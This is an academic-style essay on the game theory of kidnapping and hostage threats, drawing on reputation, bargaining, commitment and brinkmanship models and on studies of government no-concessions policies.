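Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's game but made the competitors slightly unsure whether the chain was a "strong" firm that prefers a price war to sharing the market. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) assumed that the chain always loses by fighting, but that competitors suspect it may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Applied to kidnapping, the type who carries out the threat wants to kill after a refusal under the first assumption and kills without calculating under the second, but the results are much the same.

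Suppose a kidnapper deals with two families in turn, and the second family sees what happens to the first. W is 1,200, he demands 480 each time, and killing costs a rational kidnapper 50. Both families start with p at 0.1. The solution starts with the second family and works backward.

1. The second family pays if it puts p above 0.4 and refuses if it puts p below 0.4. At exactly 0.4 it doesn't mind which it does. If it refuses, a rational kidnapper releases the hostage, since there is nobody left to impress.

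2. Suppose the first family has refused. If a rational kidnapper releases the hostage, the second family knows that he is rational and he earns nothing more. If rational kidnappers always killed at this point, a killing would tell the second family nothing, p would stay at 0.1, and he would have spent 50 for no ransom. If they never killed, a killing would prove that the kidnapper was the executing type. The second family would then pay, and a rational kidnapper could gain 430 by killing. Neither rule is an equilibrium, so he must kill with some probability x between 0 and 1.

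3. He will leave this choice to chance only if killing and releasing are equally good for him. That requires the second family to pay sometimes, which it will do only if a killing raises p to exactly 0.4. So 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9x) = 0.4, which gives x = 1/6.

4. After a killing, the second family pays with a probability y that makes the kidnapper indifferent. Killing earns him 480y − 50 and releasing earns him 0, so y = 50/480 = 5/48, or about 10 percent.

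5. If the first family refuses, the hostage dies with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.25. Refusing therefore costs it 300 on average, which is less than 480, so it refuses.

The first family would pay if p started at 0.16 or higher. A killing has to raise p to 0.4, so the total probability of a killing after a refusal is p/0.4. The family pays if this is at least 0.4, so p must be at least 0.4 × 0.4.

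When p is 0.1, a rational kidnapper gains nothing on average from seeming irrational. But the presence of a second family raises the first hostage's probability of death after a refusal from 10 percent to 25 percent. When p is 0.2, the kidnapper profits. A single family would refuse, but the first of two families pays 480. The second family then refuses, because it has learned nothing from the payment, and he lets its hostage go.

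The probabilities 1/6 and 5/48 describe how unsure each side must be about the other for neither to have an easy way to do better. They don't require either side to choose at random.

Fixing the price makes the threat to the first family much less credible. Suppose instead that a kidnapper of either type would lower his demand to 120 for the second family, the most it would pay with p at 0.1. A rational kidnapper would then always kill after a first refusal, because killing would keep p at 0.1 and earn him 120 from the second family at a cost of 50, while releasing the hostage would earn him nothing. Knowing this, the first family would pay 480, or anything up to 1,200.

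### A long line of families

At a fixed price, each additional family lowers the p needed for the first family to pay. When n families remain, including the one deciding, that family pays if p is above (D/W)^n.

| Families left | p needed for the next one to pay 480 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.0007 |

With ten families and p at 0.1, the first eight pay and a rational kidnapper collects 3,840. The ninth is in the same position as the first family in the two-family case, and it refuses. This is the only point at which he might kill anyone. Kreps and Wilson found it remarkable that such small doubts have such large effects. In their example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain likes fighting keeps competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain.

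Milgrom and Roberts found that as the doubts about the chain shrink towards zero, its threat still deters, while the probability that it ever has to carry out the threat goes to zero. The same would be true of the kidnapper, so a lack of killings isn't evidence that nobody fears one.

The families may not even need to doubt that the kidnapper is rational. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that a reputation can work even when every opponent knows the truth, provided that they aren't sure the others know it. A family that knows the kidnapper hates killing may still pay if it thinks he would kill to fool the next family. Selten's argument assumes that everyone knows the kidnapper is rational, knows that everyone else knows, and so on, but real families rarely know that much.

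Still, reputation can help a kidnapper only if he expects more victims. In the two-family example, if the chance of a second kidnapping is below 50/480, or about 10 percent, a further ransom can't repay him for killing the first hostage. If killing costs him more than 480, he would need several later families to make it worthwhile. He must also let later families know that he is the same man, without revealing his identity to the police.

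For a killing to make the kidnapper's future threats credible, later families must take it as a sign that he will kill again. Kreps and Wilson found other equilibria in which a firm that fights looks weaker afterwards, so even a strong firm prefers to share the market. They excluded these by assuming that fighting never makes a firm look less tough. A killing that looked like panic or a botched rescue might not meet that assumption.

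He also needs a reputation for releasing hostages after payment. Cartwright and Cartwright (2019), in *Ransomware and Reputation*, model this reputation with a game in which a criminal attacks one victim after another and returning the files costs him a little. If no victim trusts him again after he cheats once, even a very impatient criminal does better by returning the files. In their example, where the cost is 1 percent of the most any victim would pay, he returns the files as long as a dollar from the next victim is worth at least 2 cents to him today.

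If victims can't tell one criminal from another, a criminal's own record doesn't affect what they expect, so he never returns any files. Cartwright and Cartwright also consider victims who look at how the last few paying victims fared. If victims look only at the most recent case, a patient criminal always returns the files. If they average over many cases, he can cheat now and then without losing much trust. Survey evidence that Cartwright and Cartwright cite suggests that about half of victims who pay get their data back.

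### When the family may be stubborn too

Families and governments can have reputations to protect too. Some would refuse to pay whatever happened, and others want the kidnapper to think they would refuse. Kreps and Wilson found that when both sides may be tough, the game becomes a contest of "chicken", in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, built a theory of bargaining on this idea. Two players are dividing a sum of money, and the shares they demand add up to more than the whole. Either can give in at any moment and accept the other's offer. Each may be a stubborn type that never gives in. A rational player pretends to be stubborn for as long as it seems worthwhile, because once he shows any flexibility, the other player will wait for him to give in.

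Suppose the hostage's return is worth 1,200 to the family. The kidnapper insists on 720, and the family will pay only 480. Neither gets anything if they never agree, and each week of delay makes a deal worth about 10 percent less to both. Paying 720 would leave the family 480 better off than no deal, so waiting another week costs it about 48. If the kidnapper gives in first, the family saves 240. The family is therefore indifferent between waiting and paying if the kidnapper gives in at a rate of 48/240, or 0.2, per week.

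In general, let k be the share that the kidnapper demands, f the share that the family wants to keep, and r the family's discount rate. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, gives the rate at which the kidnapper must give in as

λ = r(1 − k)/(k + f − 1).

The formula for the family is the same with the roles reversed. Each side gives in at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between giving in now and waiting, so neither gains by settling sooner.

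As the weeks pass, a side that hasn't given in looks more and more likely to be stubborn. If its initial probability of being stubborn is z, then a rational player in its position would have given in by −ln(z)/λ weeks. In equilibrium, both sides must reach this point at the same time. Otherwise one side would know that the other would never give in, and would settle at once. The side that would take longer therefore has to give in at the start with just enough probability to make the times equal.

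If each side in the example has a 0.1 probability (z) of being stubborn, neither gives in immediately, and no rational player holds out for more than about 11.5 weeks. When they reach a deal, it takes a little over two weeks on average. There is a 1 percent chance that both are stubborn and never agree. Each rational side expects a result worth 480, exactly what it would have had by giving in on the first day, because delay uses up everything it could gain by holding out.

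If the probability that the kidnapper is stubborn (z) rises to 0.2, a family that is 10 percent likely to be stubborn gives in at once half the time, and he expects 600 instead of 480. So he profits from seeming more stubborn than the family. The rational family still expects 480, because his gain comes entirely from the shorter delay.

Asking for more can backfire. Suppose z is again 0.1 for both, and the kidnapper demands 960 while the family still offers 480. The family now gains twice as much if he gives in and loses half as much by waiting, so it will hold out even when he is much less likely to give in. The kidnapper then has to give in at once about 68 percent of the time.

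When stubborn types become very rare on both sides, the delay disappears. If there are also many different demands that a stubborn type might make, the more patient side gets the larger share, as in Rubinstein's model. A family twice as impatient as the kidnapper would pay him two-thirds of the 1,200. When only one side might be stubborn, that side does as well as if it were known for certain to be tough, according to *Reputation Effects*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides. A kidnapper would benefit from being in that position, but most families can refuse to budge too.

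People seem to play the game roughly this way. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that players in a laboratory copied the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced. Absentmindedness may also cause such delays, since *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) finds that absentminded bargainers may hold out in the hope that the other side will give in.

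### When a tough reputation hurts

In the two-family example, having another victim made the kidnapper's threat stronger. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, show that a second opponent can instead weaken a threat when both negotiations happen at once. In their model, one player bargains with two others, everyone sees who gives in, and the first player is either stubborn in both disputes or in neither.

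Suppose a gang holds two hostages. One's government is famous for never paying, and the other's family has no such reputation. At first the government can wait while the gang bargains with the family. Giving in to the family would also show the government that the gang is flexible. This makes the gang more reluctant to settle, so the family has to give in faster at this stage to keep the gang from settling immediately. But once all three are bargaining, they must give in at the usual rates, and for the timing to work out, the gang may have to give in right at the start.

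Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that the player in the middle never does better than it would in two separate negotiations, and does worse when its reputation for stubbornness lies between those of its two opponents. In that case the opponent with the stronger reputation also loses, while the one with the weaker reputation gains. Linking the negotiations makes no difference if the middle player's initial reputation is at least as strong as either opponent's. So the link matters little to a gang that already terrifies everyone, but a moderately frightening gang might prefer to keep each negotiation secret from the people in the other.

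The contrast with Kreps and Wilson arises because Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's opponents can wait and may themselves be stubborn. In Kreps and Wilson's simpler model, at least, each competitor makes one decision and has no reputation of its own.

The ability to issue ultimatums can also hurt the party that has it. In Ekmekci and Zhang's *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (2024), a party with a strong case takes every chance to threaten the other with a court case or a war, and a party with a weak case sometimes bluffs by doing the same. Staying quiet can then be a sign of weakness. Being able to make such threats may help a weak party, but only if its reputation is already middling, and it never helps when almost nobody has a strong case. These threats lead to a ruling or a war whose result depends on who was in the right or who was stronger, unlike killing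 a hostage. But a kidnapper whom everyone expects to set deadlines may similarly look weak if he doesn't set any.

### Ellsberg on the uses of madness

Ellsberg's 1959 series also included a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness", according to his list of papers, *Decision Theory*. In the blackmail lecture, he used Hitler as his example of a threatener who succeeded by being irrational rather than by pretending to be. The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* reported that he had compared the Munich crisis with the dispute then under way over Berlin. Ellsberg replied in *To the Editors of the CRIMSON* that he had drawn no such policy lesson and that all six lectures were abstract analyses of threats.

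A kidnapper would gain less from seeming mad in every way than from seeming to be the type who carries out his threat if he isn't paid. That type is worth imitating only because he also reliably releases hostages whose families pay, and a reputation for general madness gives families no reason to expect that.

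## How can a kidnapper bind himself to the threat?

Reputation and pretended madness don't help a kidnapper much if the family knows that he is sane and won't kidnap again. He can still commit himself by doing something before the family answers that changes his final decision. If the family refuses in the three-move game, he gets 0 for releasing the hostage and −50 for killing the hostage, so a commitment has to make killing the better choice or take the choice away from him.

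### A forfeit

Schelling's simplest example is a man who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

A kidnapper could similarly promise to pay an accomplice a sum F if he releases the hostage without a ransom. If the family refuses to pay, releasing the hostage gives him −F and killing the hostage still gives him −50, so he kills if F is more than 50. If F is 60 and the family knows about the promise, it pays the 500 ransom, and the kidnapper owes the accomplice nothing.

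The kidnapper needs a much larger forfeit if the family can make a counter-offer. Suppose he owes 60 if he releases the hostage for less than the full 500, and the family offers 11. Accepting leaves him at −49, slightly better than the −50 from killing, so he accepts. He would have done better with no commitment. To turn down every offer below 500, he needs a forfeit of at least 550, which is the demand plus the cost of killing.

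The accomplice is another weak point because he gets nothing if the hostage dies. After a refusal, he would gladly take 25 to cancel the debt, and the kidnapper would gladly pay it. Schelling saw the same problem in the house example, where the seller could offer the third person a little money to call off the bet. He suggested betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the talks would cost too much. He also imagined firms that would hold such contracts and whose business would depend on never renegotiating them. A kidnapper has no such firm, and no court would enforce his bet.

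### Pledges, agents and machines

A public pledge works like a forfeit, except that a kidnapper who backs down loses reputation instead of money. He kills after a refusal if he values the reputation he would lose at more than 50. No single person can waive this penalty, but it only works if an audience knows both what he demanded and what he settled for. A political group that has announced a deadline has such an audience, whereas an anonymous criminal usually doesn't.

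The family can try to give the kidnapper an excuse for backing down. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can help an opponent out of a commitment by showing that a concession is consistent with it. A group that has promised to accept nothing less than "justice for the poor" might accept a gift of food to a poor district, but a demand for exactly 500 is harder to reinterpret.

The kidnapper can also leave the killing to a guard. If the expected punishment for murder is as bad for the guard as losing 50, a bonus of more than 50 for killing the hostage after a refusal makes him willing to do it. But once the family has refused, the kidnapper would rather cancel the bonus and have the hostage released, so the arrangement binds him only if he has no way to do so.

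Schelling first worked out his ideas on commitment with foreign-aid negotiations in mind, according to *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024). An American official could hold out for better terms if Congress had fixed his position by law and would not meet again in time to change it. Slantchev warns that the other side may not believe in such limits. A ruler used to being obeyed may not accept that a president can't overrule Congress. Similarly, a hostage's family may doubt that the kidnapper on the telephone is unable to overrule his guard.

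An automatic mechanism, such as a bomb on a timer, removes the option of releasing the hostage after a refusal. The family then compares losing 500 with losing 1,200, and pays. But the bomb must stop only if the family pays. A kidnapper who knows the code that stops it could also use it after a refusal, so he needs someone else to hold the code and supply it only when the money arrives. The mechanism can be somewhat unreliable, because the family will pay 500 as long as the chance that the bomb goes off despite payment is below 7/12.

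A kidnapper can strengthen the other devices by cutting communications. The family then can't make a counter-offer, so a forfeit of just over 50 is enough where he would otherwise need 550. If he can't reach his guard, he also can't call off the killing. But it isn't enough on its own, because a kidnapper who names a place for the money and then disappears with the hostage will still prefer to let the hostage go when no money comes. Cutting communications also means he won't hear if the family needs another day to raise the money.

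| Device | Payoff from releasing after a refusal | Payoff from killing | When killing is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −50 | Never |
| Forfeit F | −F | −50 | F above 50 |
| Public pledge worth R | −R | −50 | R above 50 |
| Guard with bonus B (the guard's payoffs) | 0 | B − 50 | B above 50 |
| Automatic mechanism | Not possible | −50 | No choice remains |
| Cut communications alone | 0 | −50 | Never |

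### How a commitment can fail

The kidnapper has to commit himself before the family decides. Once the family has refused, a forfeit can't change its answer and would only give him a reason to carry out a threat he would rather not carry out.

The family also has to know about the commitment. Suppose he has bound himself, but the family thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that he has. It expects to lose 360 by refusing and 500 by paying, so it refuses, and he kills the hostage. He loses 50 because of the commitment and gains nothing. Proving the commitment may be dangerous, because an accomplice who confirms the bet gives the police another person to trace. Schelling noted that a country that shows an enemy what a new weapon can do may similarly help the enemy prepare a defence.

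The family has less to fear if the kidnapper can back out, and it will refuse to pay 500 if it thinks the chance that he can is more than 7/12. Vague terms make backing out easier, because after a refusal both sides would like to find that the threat doesn't apply. Schelling therefore advised tying a threat to acts that everyone can see. "Leave the money under the bridge by noon" is a better condition than "cooperate".

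Finally, the penalty must apply only if the family refuses. Suppose the kidnapper owes his accomplice 60 whenever the hostage comes home alive. If he can keep the ransom either way, he will kill the hostage even after the family pays. The family can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay.

### When both sides commit at once

The family can also try to bind itself, for instance to a limit on what it will pay. If both sides commit before either knows what the other has done, their commitments may rule out any deal. Schelling illustrated this with two people who bargain by post, each bound as soon as he signs his letter.

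Suppose the hostage's return is worth 1,200 to the family, and the two sides would settle on a ransom of 600 if neither were bound. The kidnapper can try to bind himself to accept no less than 900, and the family can try to bind itself to pay no more than 300. Each attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time. If both succeed, there is no deal and neither side gains anything.

If the family doesn't try to bind itself, the kidnapper expects 720 by trying and 600 by not trying. If the family does try, he expects 504 by trying and 480 by not trying. So he tries either way, and the family does too, for the same reasons. Each then expects 504, and 16 percent of the time they reach no deal. Each would have got 600 if neither had tried. If attempts succeeded more than half the time, each side would want to try only if the other didn't.

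The economist Vincent Crawford used uncertainty of this kind in 1982 to explain why rational people sometimes fail to agree. In his theory, bargainers take a position before they know how hard it will be to abandon, and each then learns this only about his own position. In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta studies a version in which each side also learns how hard it would be for the other to back down before deciding whether to hold firm. A kidnapper who goes to the newspapers faces similar uncertainty, since he can't know beforehand how much attention his demand will get.

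Slantchev points out that the first side to make an irreversible commitment gains an advantage. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry, which makes it more likely that both will commit before seeing what the other has done.

### Committing to a risk

A kidnapper who can't commit himself to killing the hostage may be able to commit himself to a risk of it. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose W is 1,200 and a family that can only pay or refuse has a 20 percent chance of getting its money back. It will pay up to 1,500 if refusal means certain execution, but a kidnapper who wants only 500 needs refusal to carry a one-third risk of death.

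Whether the hostage dies has to depend on something the kidnapper doesn't fully control. If he says only that he might kill, Schelling argued, he admits that he still has the choice, and the family knows he would choose not to kill. In Selten's model, the killing depends on the kidnapper's temper. A kidnapper without such a temper might leave the hostage with a nervous guard who has a loaded gun, or keep a sick hostage without medicine.

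A threat to risk killing the hostage is easier to believe when the risk is smaller, because the kidnapper expects to lose less by carrying it out. With a one-third risk of a killing, he loses about 17 on average, so a forfeit of 17 will make him willing to run it, while he would need a forfeit of just over 50 to kill for certain. But he still needs some reason to run the risk, such as a forfeit or the hope of a later payment.

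The smaller risk also costs the kidnapper less if the threat fails. Some families can't raise the money however frightened they are, and others never receive the message. Suppose killing the hostage would cost him 5,000 instead of 50, and he expects 400 from a family that pays, after allowing for the chance that the police recover the ransom. Committing himself to a certain killing is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 7 percent of families fail to pay, while committing himself to a one-third chance of killing is worthwhile up to about 19 percent. The one-third risk also gives the hostage of a family that can't pay a two-thirds chance of surviving.

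Threatening a risk of war rather than certain war gives only a small advantage when the risk must be high to work. Slantchev gives an example in which a country must decide whether to resist a challenger who may be weak or tough. A tough challenger will attack anyway, and a weak one will back down only if resistance carries at least an 80 percent risk of war. If resistance makes war certain whenever the challenger attacks, the country resists only when the chance that the challenger is tough is below 80 percent. If resistance carries an 80 percent risk instead, the country resists when that chance is below about 83 percent.

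Some threats are dangerous before the other side has time to respond. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun on him. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car is going dangerously fast, and by then they may crash before the hitchhiker can comply. The driver therefore has to choose a speed whose risk he can bear for a few moments.

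### Brinkmanship

If a kidnapper withholds medicine and each day without it carries a 5 percent risk of death, the hostage's total risk reaches about 34 percent after eight days. Schelling compared this kind of brinkmanship to two people standing on a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. Neither has to jump, but whoever goes further down may slip and pull the other with him.

Like the extortionist who risks a hostage's life after each missed payment, the kidnapper may risk killing the hostage even though he would never choose to kill. If he can still get a ransom of 500, he gains by running a 5 percent risk when he thinks there is more than about a 0.5 percent chance that the family will then pay. Here too, the threat unravels if everyone knows which day will be the last.

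In some of Schwarz and Sonin's equilibria, the aggressor takes such risks at regular intervals and would lose his credibility if he skipped one. War can then break out even though neither side wanted it or made a mistake.

In other models, both sides can raise the risk. *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (Nalebuff, 1986) and *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) apply brinkmanship to nuclear weapons. In Powell's account, a state decides at each stage whether to give in or accept a little more risk. The crisis ends when one side gives in or events get out of control. Powell defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of disaster it would run to win.

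The same definition applies to the kidnapping. By holding out, the family hopes to save 500 but risks losing 1,200, so its resolve is 500/1,200, or about 42 percent. The kidnapper hopes to gain 500 and risks losing 50, so his resolve is 500/550, or about 91 percent. If both sides know this, the family pays at once, because it would be the first to give in anyway. If killing cost the kidnapper more than 700, the family would have more resolve and he would get nothing. In the three-move game, by contrast, a cost of 1 ruined the threat just as a cost of 5,000 did.

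On Powell's account, a crisis happens only when the two sides are unsure which of them has more resolve. In his earlier paper, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, he found that the side with more resolve may lose such a crisis, and that having more resolve can even make a side less likely to win. According to Slantchev, this can happen because only very determined kidnappers will challenge a family known to take risks. When one does, the family has more reason to be afraid and may give in sooner.

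All these models require a danger that the kidnapper can't stop. If he can bring the medicine at any time, the family may wait for him to lose his nerve. Schelling thought that starting even a danger the kidnapper can stop could help, because without it the side making the demand loses if nobody acts.

It is less clear that brinkmanship works in practice. The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models as a game of chicken played over time. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could start without anyone deciding to start it, and that they deliberately used this risk to pressure the Soviet Union. But a book by Reiter, which Gleditsch summarises, finds essentially no historical cases of successful coercion through brinkmanship. Both can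 be right, because Trachtenberg's evidence is about what the officials believed and tried to do, and the Soviet Union may have backed down for other reasons.

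## Can the victim defeat the threat by committing first?

A kidnapper commits to carrying out his threat to frighten a family into paying, but the family can commit earlier, before there is a hostage, to never paying. If every potential kidnapper knew the family would never pay, none would have a financial reason to take one of its members.

Some families have this protection because they are poor. In Selten's main example, kidnapping isn't worthwhile if the family can raise no more than 250. A richer family would have to pledge not to pay, but the pledge can work even if the kidnapper isn't sure the family would keep it. He expects to gain 200 from a family that pays 500 and to lose 225 on one that offers nothing, so he won't kidnap if he thinks there is more than about a 47 percent chance that the family will keep its pledge.

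But the kidnapper has good reason to doubt the family's pledge not to pay. Once he has the hostage, the family expects to lose 600 by refusing and only 400 by paying. The pledge has already failed to prevent the kidnapping, so the family would now rather break it, just as the kidnapper would rather not carry out his threat.

A forfeit could solve this problem, as it could for the kidnapper. The smallest ransom that makes the crime worthwhile is 250, which costs the family 200 on average. The family will refuse even this ransom if it would owe someone a forfeit of more than 400 for paying. If a kidnapper takes a hostage anyway, perhaps because he hasn't heard about the forfeit, the family refuses and the hostage has an even chance of dying. As with the kidnapper's forfeit, everyone involved would then gain by cancelling it.

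### When a government pledges not to concede

Governments are better placed than families to make such a pledge, because they expect to face more kidnappers and have a reputation to protect. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes the reasoning behind the policy of the United States and Israel, which is that hostage-takers will stop taking hostages if they have nothing to gain.

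In *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to bind itself in this way. They modeled the question as a game with four steps.

1. The government decides how much to spend on protection. More spending makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail.
2. The terrorists decide whether to attack, based on their chances of seizing hostages and of winning a concession.
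3. If they attack, the attempt fails or they seize hostages.
4. If they have hostages, the government concedes or refuses.

When the government makes its pledge, it doesn't know how much a refusal will cost, because that depends on whom the terrorists seize.

Let H be the cost of refusing, K the cost of conceding, and F the penalty for breaking the pledge, such as a loss of reputation. The government abandons the pledge when

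H > K + F.

For example, suppose K is 600 and H is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. If breaking the pledge carries no penalty, the government concedes whenever H is above 600, which is 40 percent of the time.

Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed in seizing hostages. A concession is worth 1,000 to the terrorists, while a refusal or a failed attempt leaves them 100 worse off than if they had not attacked. If they expect a concession with probability g, an attack is worth

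0.5[1,000g − 100(1 − g)] − 0.5 × 100 = 550g − 100.

The terrorists attack if g is above about 18 percent, so they would attack a government that gives in 40 percent of the time, even though it usually refuses. A penalty of 219 would stop the attacks by bringing g just below 18 percent. Spending enough on protection to cut the terrorists' chance of seizing hostages from 50 percent to below about 23 percent would also stop them.

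These calculations assume that the terrorists can't choose a hostage whom the government would find especially hard to abandon. If they can, they need only one case in which H exceeds K + F. Sandler and Arce cite Ma'alot in May 1974, when Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for captured schoolchildren. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration, which also had a policy of refusing, traded arms for the release of three Americans, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen.

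A pledge also does not deter terrorists who gain from a refusal. If publicity made a refusal worth 150 to them instead of −100, an attack would be worth 25 even if they were certain the government would never concede. If they also welcomed a failed attempt, as a group seeking martyrdom might, no amount of protection would deter them.

Against such a group, the government does better if it stays free to concede. Without a penalty, it loses the lower of H and 600, which averages 420 for each successful seizure and 210 for each attack. If it has bound itself never to concede, it loses H every time, which averages 250 for each attack. With these numbers, binding itself is worthwhile only if doing so prevents more than 16 percent of attacks.

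Sandler and Arce list four assumptions behind the simple argument for the policy: the pledge is credible, the government knows the costs in advance, terrorists gain only from concessions, and spending on protection is high enough to stop them from seizing anyone. They doubt all four, and in their later chapter *Terrorism* (2007) they count at least five unstated assumptions that seldom hold in practice. They suggest that a government might need a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment to stop itself from conceding. However, an amendment that made concessions impossible would do so even when H was highest.

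Each side may be unsure what kind of opponent it faces. *Calculating Terror* (Laster 2013), a master's thesis, models two types of government and two types of terrorist. A strong government always refuses. A weak one would bargain with a "kidnapper", who wants only the concession, but not with a "killer", who kills the hostages whatever the government does. A weak government can therefore benefit from being mistaken for a strong one, much as a rational kidnapper benefits from being mistaken for one who always executes. In the example above, a weak government would be safe from kidnappers who thought there was at least an 82 percent chance that it was strong.

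A government's pledge to refuse is more credible when the captor might be a killer, who would kill the hostages even after a concession. Suppose the hostages' deaths would be a loss of 1,000 to a weak government, and a concession would be a loss of 600. The hostages die if the government refuses, and conceding saves them only if the captor is a kidnapper rather than a killer. Conceding is then worthwhile only if the chance that he is a kidnapper is above 60 percent. A group that has killed hostages after getting what it wanted therefore makes it easier for the next government to refuse.

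### How the American policy began

In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) traces the policy to a series of kidnappings of American diplomats. At first, the United States mainly wanted the country where a kidnapping took place to deal with it. In 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador, and several other governments made similar exchanges with tacit American approval.

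In 1970 the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, kidnapped the American official Dan Mitrione and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. Uruguay refused, but the United States urged it to negotiate and considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. According to cables published much later, American officials also urged Uruguay to warn the kidnappers that it would execute Tupamaro prisoners if Mitrione died. The Tupamaros killed him ten days after the kidnapping.

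The United States made the public commitment in March 1973, after the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. The group demanded, among other things, the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. When reporters asked President Nixon about this demand, he said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The captors heard his answer on the news and killed both Americans and a Belgian official within hours.

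This answer came too late to prevent the kidnapping. It may have discouraged later ones, but the captors also learned from it that the United States would give them nothing for the hostages they already had. A victim who commits after a kidnapping immediately gives up the chance to trade for the hostages, and benefits only if the commitment deters future kidnappers.

Later kidnappers could also find reasons to doubt the policy, and such doubts make it hard for a government to build a reputation for refusing. Private companies and other governments kept paying for American hostages, and the secret arms sales of the 1980s became public. Jenkins adds that some terrorists believed successful rescues were disguised deals.

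### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

A victim can also commit himself by becoming unable to respond to a threat. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives an example called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open a safe full of gold. He threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away.

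The owner thinks opening the safe would be a mistake. Once the robber has the gold, he may kill the owner and his children to stop them from describing his car to the police. Ignoring the threat is no better, because the robber may shoot one child to prove that he is serious. The owner therefore has both of the problems that a hostage's family can face, since he believes the threat and doesn't believe that complying will make anyone safe.

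The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it before the robber can stop him. He is soon reeling around the room, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. No threat can now make him open the safe, so the robber can only run away. The owner also seems less likely to write down the robber's license plate number, which gives the robber less reason to kill him.

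Parfit uses the case to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The drug might lead the owner to harm himself or his children, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the risk that the robber will kill them. Parfit still thinks that what the owner does under the drug is irrational, and calls the case one of "rational irrationality". Whether he is right about acts that follow from a useful intention is a separate dispute, which also concerns the kidnapper deciding whether to kill.

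The case also shows that irrationality does not always favour the person making the threat. Selten's kidnapper benefits from his temper because it makes a low offer dangerous, whereas Parfit's owner benefits from his madness because the robber's threats no longer affect what he does. A threat works only if the victim cares about the harm and acts to avoid it. The drugged owner does not meet this condition, so the threat fails even if the robber would certainly carry it out.

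So the useful kind of irrationality is different for each side. If the owner just became angry and unpredictable, he might still open the safe, and the robber would have reason to keep threatening him. The owner's plan works because the robber is still sane enough to see that shooting would gain him nothing. If the robber had taken the same drug, he would be no easier to negotiate with and might shoot the children for no reason.

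The robber also has to see the change. In Parfit's story he watches it happen, but a family would have to convince a kidnapper over the telephone. He would probably assume they were pretending, since every sane family would like to seem indifferent to threats. The drug in the story needs to last only until the police come, whereas a family might have to stay mad for months, and a government that wanted this kind of protection would need it permanently.

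### Do concessions encourage kidnapping?

If concessions lead to more kidnappings, refusing one kidnapper protects other people. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimates the size of this effect from counts of terrorist kidnappings. It divides countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. Its statistical model allows the usual rate of kidnapping to jump at certain dates, so it doesn't treat a lasting change in terrorism as a response to the latest ransom.

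Brandt and colleagues found that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more in 1978–2013. Deaths among the terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

These are large effects, but governments don't make concessions at random. A group that is growing stronger may both win more concessions and take more hostages, even if the concessions don't cause the hostage-taking. The model's changing rates deal with some of this problem, but probably not all of it.

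Jenkins doubts that a policy of refusing concessions deters kidnappers. In the Global Terrorism Database, kidnappers took 356 American nationals between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 British, 143 French and 108 German. The United States and Britain have the clearest policies against concessions, while France and Germany are widely presumed to pay. He concludes that research by RAND and other institutions shows little evidence that kidnappers choose victims by nationality.

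The totals are weak evidence by themselves, as Jenkins recognises. More Americans than Germans may have been living or travelling in dangerous places, so the risk to each American could have been lower even though more Americans were kidnapped. The database also includes many kidnappings that the policy couldn't have affected. In 118 of the American cases the kidnappers are unknown, and most of these look like the work of criminal gangs, which don't care whether a government or a family pays.

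RAND's early research compared countries in Latin America. Brazil made concessions, Uruguay did not, and in Argentina the government refused while companies paid. Kidnappings had fallen in all three by the mid-1970s, and the researchers attributed this more to the destruction of the kidnapping groups than to any policy on concessions. Families in the United States also routinely pay ransoms, often with the FBI's help, but kidnappers there are likely to go to prison and the crime is less common. This fits Selten's model, in which a high enough chance of capture makes kidnapping unprofitable even if every family pays.

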